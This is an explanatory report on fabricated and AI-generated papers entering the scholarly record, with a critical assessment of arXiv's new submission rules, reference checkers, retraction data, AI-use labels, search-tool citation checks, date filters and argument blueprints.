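Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and a thousand would provide only slightly more. Nobody has established the right correlation for AI research systems, and it could be close to zero for systems that collect their own data with different methods.

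Bao and colleagues built a simulation on a similar assumption, in which AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike and hides null results. In the simulation, knowledge grew most at a moderate level of AI use. They present this result as an illustration of how a field might suffer, not as evidence that one has. In real papers, abstracts without null statements had been getting less common, but they became more common after ChatGPT's release. Polishing alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the share of null statements stayed the same when they had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts.

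### Criticism, replication and neglect

Most weak claims never get as far as bixonimania did, and critics sometimes stop them quickly. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report about a man with no symptoms whose heart was in his abdomen. Readers suspected that its images came from a 2015 April Fools' article about "Tin Man Syndrome." A week after a news story about the report, the journal retracted it and five other papers that shared authors with it, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. One author later told Retraction Watch that the case was fake but defended the other five papers.

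The Web of Science listed no citations to any of the six papers. This is encouraging, but all six were less than a year old, and most papers take longer than that to be cited. The report had already passed whatever review the journal gave it. Critics had an unusually good clue in the recycled images, and a plausible result without them would be much harder to challenge.

Replication can correct a claim even when nobody suspects fraud. Suppose a laboratory runs the green-light experiment and finds no improvement, a result ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A reader who had correctly treated five papers as one source would lower the claim's probability from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. A reader who had counted all five as independent would lower it from 71 percent to about 20 percent, and might still think the idea worth pursuing.

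Laboratories seldom repeat obscure experiments, however, and a failed replication helps only people who hear about it. In the beta amyloid literature, authors mostly left out the contrary data, although nobody had refuted it.

When papers go unnoticed, readers are protected from the bad ones without any effort, but they also miss sound corrections. Chatbot users may be less protected, because a chatbot can retrieve a paper that nobody has cited.

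AI models can also catch fakes. A model that read all of *Bixonimania* could hardly miss the statement that its participants were made up. In the dataset experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues, the agents caught many altered files once they were told to check where data came from. After *Nature*'s article, when chatbots could find news stories calling bixonimania a hoax, several began to give correct answers about it. But a chatbot asked about green light and memory would still find only the man's paper and the articles that repeat it.

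## What safeguards stop and what they miss

Repositories, indexes and AI companies can act against a bad paper when someone submits it, after it has entered the record, or when a search tool or a model uses it. Most current measures respond to the number of papers a person submits or to obvious carelessness.

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers | In force since October 2025 | The type of paper |
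| arXiv's endorsement rule | Tightened in January 2026 | Whether an established author vouches for a newcomer |
| arXiv's one-year ban | Announced in May 2026 | Visible carelessness with AI |
| arXiv's cap on submissions | In force since October 2026 | The number of papers per person |
| Reference checkers | Available | References that match no known work |
| Retraction data in indexes | In use | A journal's decision to withdraw a paper |
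| Labels for AI involvement | Mostly written statements | What authors choose to disclose |
| Citation checks in AI search tools | In use | Citations to papers the tool did not retrieve |
| Provenance audits | Tested in an experiment | Data of doubtful origin |
| Collections from before 2023 | Possible now | The date of a paper |
| Blueprints (maps of a paper's argument) | Prototype | Claims without stated support |

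Only retraction data, provenance audits and blueprints directly address the evidence for a claim. arXiv's rule on reviews does so indirectly, by relying on referees.

### Reviews and position papers

Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles and position papers only after they pass peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must include proof, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of which it described as little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules, since it had always accepted such papers only at its moderators' discretion. The Decoder points out that the rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers, and Antoniak estimates that most machine-written papers are in that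 group.

Referees may notice false claims that a moderator would miss, but honest authors have to wait months for their reviews. Some authors will publish elsewhere instead. Stanford Digital Repository told the university's researchers affected by the rule that they could publish the same papers there and get a DOI immediately. Indexes such as OpenAlex collect from many repositories, so a paper that arXiv turns away can still appear in the same search results.

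The social science server SocArXiv tried a broader filter. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI, except for some empirical studies of AI in society, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). This eased the moderators' workload and gave them time to write an AI policy. But because the filter was based on subject, it would have excluded a careful test of a chatbot and let through a fabricated study of sleep.

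### Endorsement

Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough to submit a first paper to arXiv. Now an established arXiv author in the same field must endorse the newcomer, according to Jones (2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who helps run arXiv, told Jones that the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions. Endorsers typically need between two and five papers that arXiv posted within the past five years, not counting the last three months, according to arXiv's *How do I become an endorser?*

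arXiv asks endorsers to refuse people who don't know the basics of the field, but endorsers don't have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct. The man with the green-light paper would have to find a scientist willing to vouch for him, which is an obstacle. But people who have already posted in a section need no endorsement there, so the rule doesn't stop an established author who starts uploading invented results.

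The new rule is hardest on independent researchers. *Open Letter* (2026), written by one of them, describes a request that arXiv create a provisional route for first-time authors, with review by arXiv itself. The writer also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and reports that arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one side of the dispute, but the general complaint is plausible. The rule also applies to university researchers, but a graduate student can ask a supervisor, while someone outside a university may know nobody who qualifies.

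A provisional route would be fairer, but it would need more of the moderators' time, which arXiv is short of. People without an endorser can still submit to a journal or post the paper on their own website.

### The one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in a table with real numbers. Authors may still use AI. A section chair must confirm a moderator's finding before the ban takes effect, according to The Next Web.

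arXiv officials have described the terms after the ban differently. Dietterich wrote that authors would have to get any later paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv would take it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes this condition in "a number of cases" and typically lifts it after three such papers.

Sigurðsson also said that arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for a paper if they agreed to appear on it. If someone added a name without permission, arXiv would generally report it to the relevant institution. A physics collaboration with thousands of members would not lose its access because of one person. arXiv would ask the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper, and arXiv might also suspend that person.

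Reese Richardson, who studies research fraud, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. He told Times Higher Education that staff must judge each case and answer appeals, and that if they pursue only a few cases, other authors have little reason to change (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). The audit by Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points. If 3.6% of 40,000 monthly submissions contained invented references, moderators would have about 1,440 cases a month.

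But the ban could be useful even if arXiv rarely applies it to an author with one bad reference. In a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson wrote that the extra penalties are largely meant to stop people from repeatedly submitting terrible manuscripts. Banning a few hundred of these people could save a lot of work. Anna Abalkina, another researcher who studies fraud, told Times Higher Education that she welcomes the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills and because authors can appeal.

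The ban catches carelessness much better than dishonesty. An author who invents an experiment can avoid it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking every reference. An honest author could be banned for copying one nonexistent work from Google Scholar. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson warns that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and authors adapt to the tools.

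### The cap on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit up to two new papers to arXiv per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. The limit covers all subjects together, and rejected papers count toward it, as Avasthi notes. A separate limit allows one revision a week after a paper's fifth version. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted too much, but they decided case by case.

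arXiv's announcement, by Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 submissions. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with weak papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

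Submissions rose again in October, the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily average rose only about 1 percent, from about 1,345 to 1,360. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of nearly 3 percent a month. Growth may have slowed a little, but submissions vary with the season and one month is too short to tell.

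The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of the cap's success. Suppose 200 people who each used to send 20 papers a month now send two. Moderators would receive 3,600 fewer papers from them, but the total wouldn't fall if 3,600 other people each submitted one. The number of support tickets and the time authors wait would be better measures.

The cap should work best against bulk uploads. Putting the 1,655 fake-journal records from Zenodo on arXiv within two months would require at least 414 endorsed accounts. The cap also gives authors a reason to combine several thin papers into one, but it doesn't stop anyone from submitting two invented studies a month.

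telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having different co-authors submit, because it applies only to the person who uploads the paper. A productive scientist who works alone has no such option. Avasthi's objection that moderators' time now limits the pace of science is therefore strongest for people working without collaborators.

### Reference checkers

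A reference checker looks up each reference in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then compares the title, authors, year and DOI with the records it finds. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers and found that they produced many false alarms. They recommend using the tools for a first screening and having a person review anything the tools flag.

Tay found fewer false alarms in a small test of references from two AI search tools. The checker matched 93 of 100 references with high confidence and flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real. Some lacked a DOI, some had different titles as preprints and published articles, and one title was missing a word.

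Even a 7 percent error rate would produce too many false alarms for arXiv's staff. The roughly 860,000 references in arXiv papers from August 2025 would have produced about 60,000, some 18 times the number of fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated. But an author with 50 references would have only three or four extra entries to check. It therefore makes more sense for authors to run the check before they submit, and for moderators to concentrate on papers with many flags.

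Tay cites a survey in which 41.5 percent of 97 researchers said they copy and paste reference data without checking it.

Checking references takes honest authors little effort and could remove many citations of nonexistent works from the record. But someone submitting an AI-generated paper about sleep could cite thirty real studies and pass the check.

### Retraction data

Retractions are one of the few signals in the scholarly record that come from somebody examining a paper's content. Crossref, which acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023, passes the data to indexes such as OpenAlex, so a search tool can flag or exclude retracted papers.

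Filtering out retracted papers works well because OpenAlex marks nearly all of them correctly. The bigger problem is that journals often don't retract suspect papers. A search tool that dropped every retracted paper would still keep more than 15,000 articles in which the Problematic Paper Screener had found at least five tortured phrases.

Retracting a paper also doesn't automatically affect papers that relied on it. Tay warns that this is especially risky in reviews, where later authors may repeat an unreliable claim many times. If ten reviews had summarized a study before a journal retracted it, a search tool could exclude the study and still give its result from one of the reviews.

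### Labels for AI involvement

arXiv requires authors to report significant use of generative AI in the paper itself, and it doesn't allow them to list a model as an author. A careful reader can find such a statement, but a search engine can't easily filter by it, because authors put it in different places and word it differently. A machine-readable label would be a standard field in the paper's metadata, with values such as "language editing" or "text and analysis generated by AI." DataCite's six required fields don't include one.

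A field for disclosing AI use would help researchers count AI-generated papers, and developers could use it to limit machine-written text in their training data. But it would depend on authors' honesty, and *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* found that hardly any of the articles it flagged disclosed a model's help. If search tools excluded labeled papers, honest authors would lose readers, which would give others another reason to leave the field blank.

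A watermark can reveal AI-generated text even when the author doesn't disclose it. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes how a model chooses between suitable words, which creates a statistical pattern that software can detect. Thorough rewriting weakens the pattern, and an author can avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one.

Labels and watermarks don't show whether a claim is true, so a filter based on them would remove correct machine-written proofs and keep fraudulent papers by human authors.

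### Citation checks in AI search tools

Tay describes one way for an AI search tool to avoid inventing references. The tool retrieves papers and gives each a tag, such as R1 or R2. The model writes an answer with these tags in place of references. Ordinary code then checks that every tag belongs to a paper the tool retrieved, and sends the answer back to the model if one doesn't. If all the tags match, the code replaces them with links and bibliographic details from the index. The model can't make up an author or a journal because the code fills in those details.

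The green-light paper would pass this check because it is a real record in the index. Tay acknowledges that the method assumes the index isn't polluted with fake papers.

The model can also misrepresent a paper it cites correctly. Some newer tools check for this. SemanticCite, for example, compares a claim with the cited paper's full text and rates it as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. The man's paper reports an 18 percent improvement, so SemanticCite could catch an answer claiming that green light cures insomnia, but it would rate an answer that repeated the 18 percent figure as supported.

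A tool can only do better by examining the evidence behind a paper, as the provenance audit by Gyevnár and colleagues did for datasets. This takes more searching for each source and may turn up little on a rare topic.

### Source weighting

Search tools can also give less weight to unreviewed papers. In the earlier retrieval example, the man's paper ranked first with a score of 0.86, followed by the student's article at 0.79 and three genuine studies at 0.64, 0.58 and 0.51. If the man's paper and the student's article were both unreviewed and the operator multiplied their scores by 0.7, the man's paper would drop to about 0.60 and second place, behind one genuine study. But if a journal had published the student's article, which contains the same invented figure, the article would keep its score and move into first place.

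On a topic with more genuine studies, a heavier penalty could push the man's paper out of the results. It would also push out good preprints, including recent findings that no journal has had time to review. So source weighting is most useful when reviewed papers already answer the question well, and the operator could apply a smaller penalty when they don't.

### Collections from before 2023

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so a collection that ends then contains very little machine-written research. Users can get a similar result by setting a date limit in a scholarly index.

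A date filter has to use dates that authors can't change. Filtering by the dates depositors typed in would have let in many of the backdated fake-journal records on Zenodo. Filtering by DataCite's registration times would have excluded nearly all of them, but also real articles from 2015 that someone first deposited last year.

Even a perfect date limit would leave older fraud in place, including nearly all the articles that Richardson and colleagues linked through shared images. A frozen collection also lacks later corrections, so a 2019 paper that a journal retracted in 2024 could still appear sound.

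The biggest drawback is losing almost four years of research. This may not matter much to a historian of medicine, but a doctor asking about current treatments would get outdated answers. One compromise is to search both old and new papers and show which parts of an answer depend only on recent, unreviewed work. For training, developers could keep using the older text and add newer papers only if they pass stricter checks, which would also reduce the risk of model collapse.

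### Making papers easier to check

Ma argues that none of this will be enough while papers remain cheap to generate and expensive to check. Scientists can keep up only if the number of papers $N$ times the average cost of checking one, $v$, stays within the time they have available, $C$:

$$N \times v \le C$$

arXiv's cap tries to reduce $N$. Between September 2024 and September 2026, monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled, so with the same number of hours, moderators would have to check each one in about half the time. Ma wants to reduce $v$ by having authors do more of the work.

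Ma proposes that authors publish a blueprint alongside each paper. A blueprint breaks the argument into claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and records how they connect, such as whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. Readers can then examine one connection at a time without first reconstructing the argument from the prose. The idea comes from mathematics, where large teams divide a long proof into small statements and check them separately in Lean.

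The extra work could easily save time overall. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each of 30 readers half an hour, the net saving is five hours. But if only five people ever examine the paper, the blueprint takes more time than it saves. Ma acknowledges that blueprints require expert judgment and that the best way to divide an argument varies between fields. Only a prototype exists so far.

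Ma doubts that better AI offers a simpler solution. Paper mills can keep using unreliable models as long as plausible papers bring rewards, and a better generator can produce thousands of papers while checkers must still examine each one. The second point is weaker where checking is automatic. Lean can check thousands of proofs without a referee, and Gehrunger's search for counterexamples found serious errors in posted mathematics papers. But software can't confirm that a reported experiment took place, such as whether anyone slept under a green lamp.

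A model could also write a blueprint for the green-light paper, with a claim about memory, a supporting experiment on forty people and a list of sensible assumptions. Every connection would look correct. The blueprint would still help a skeptical reader by showing that the claim depends on one experiment. The reader could then ask for the raw data and the ethics approval. An archive would have to require such records from the start to make fabrication harder, and even those can be faked.

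These requirements would take time that researchers without assistants may not have. But they could give outsiders a fairer chance, because an archive could judge them by their records instead of their connections. An independent mathematician with a proof in Lean, for example, could show that it was correct without knowing anyone at a university.
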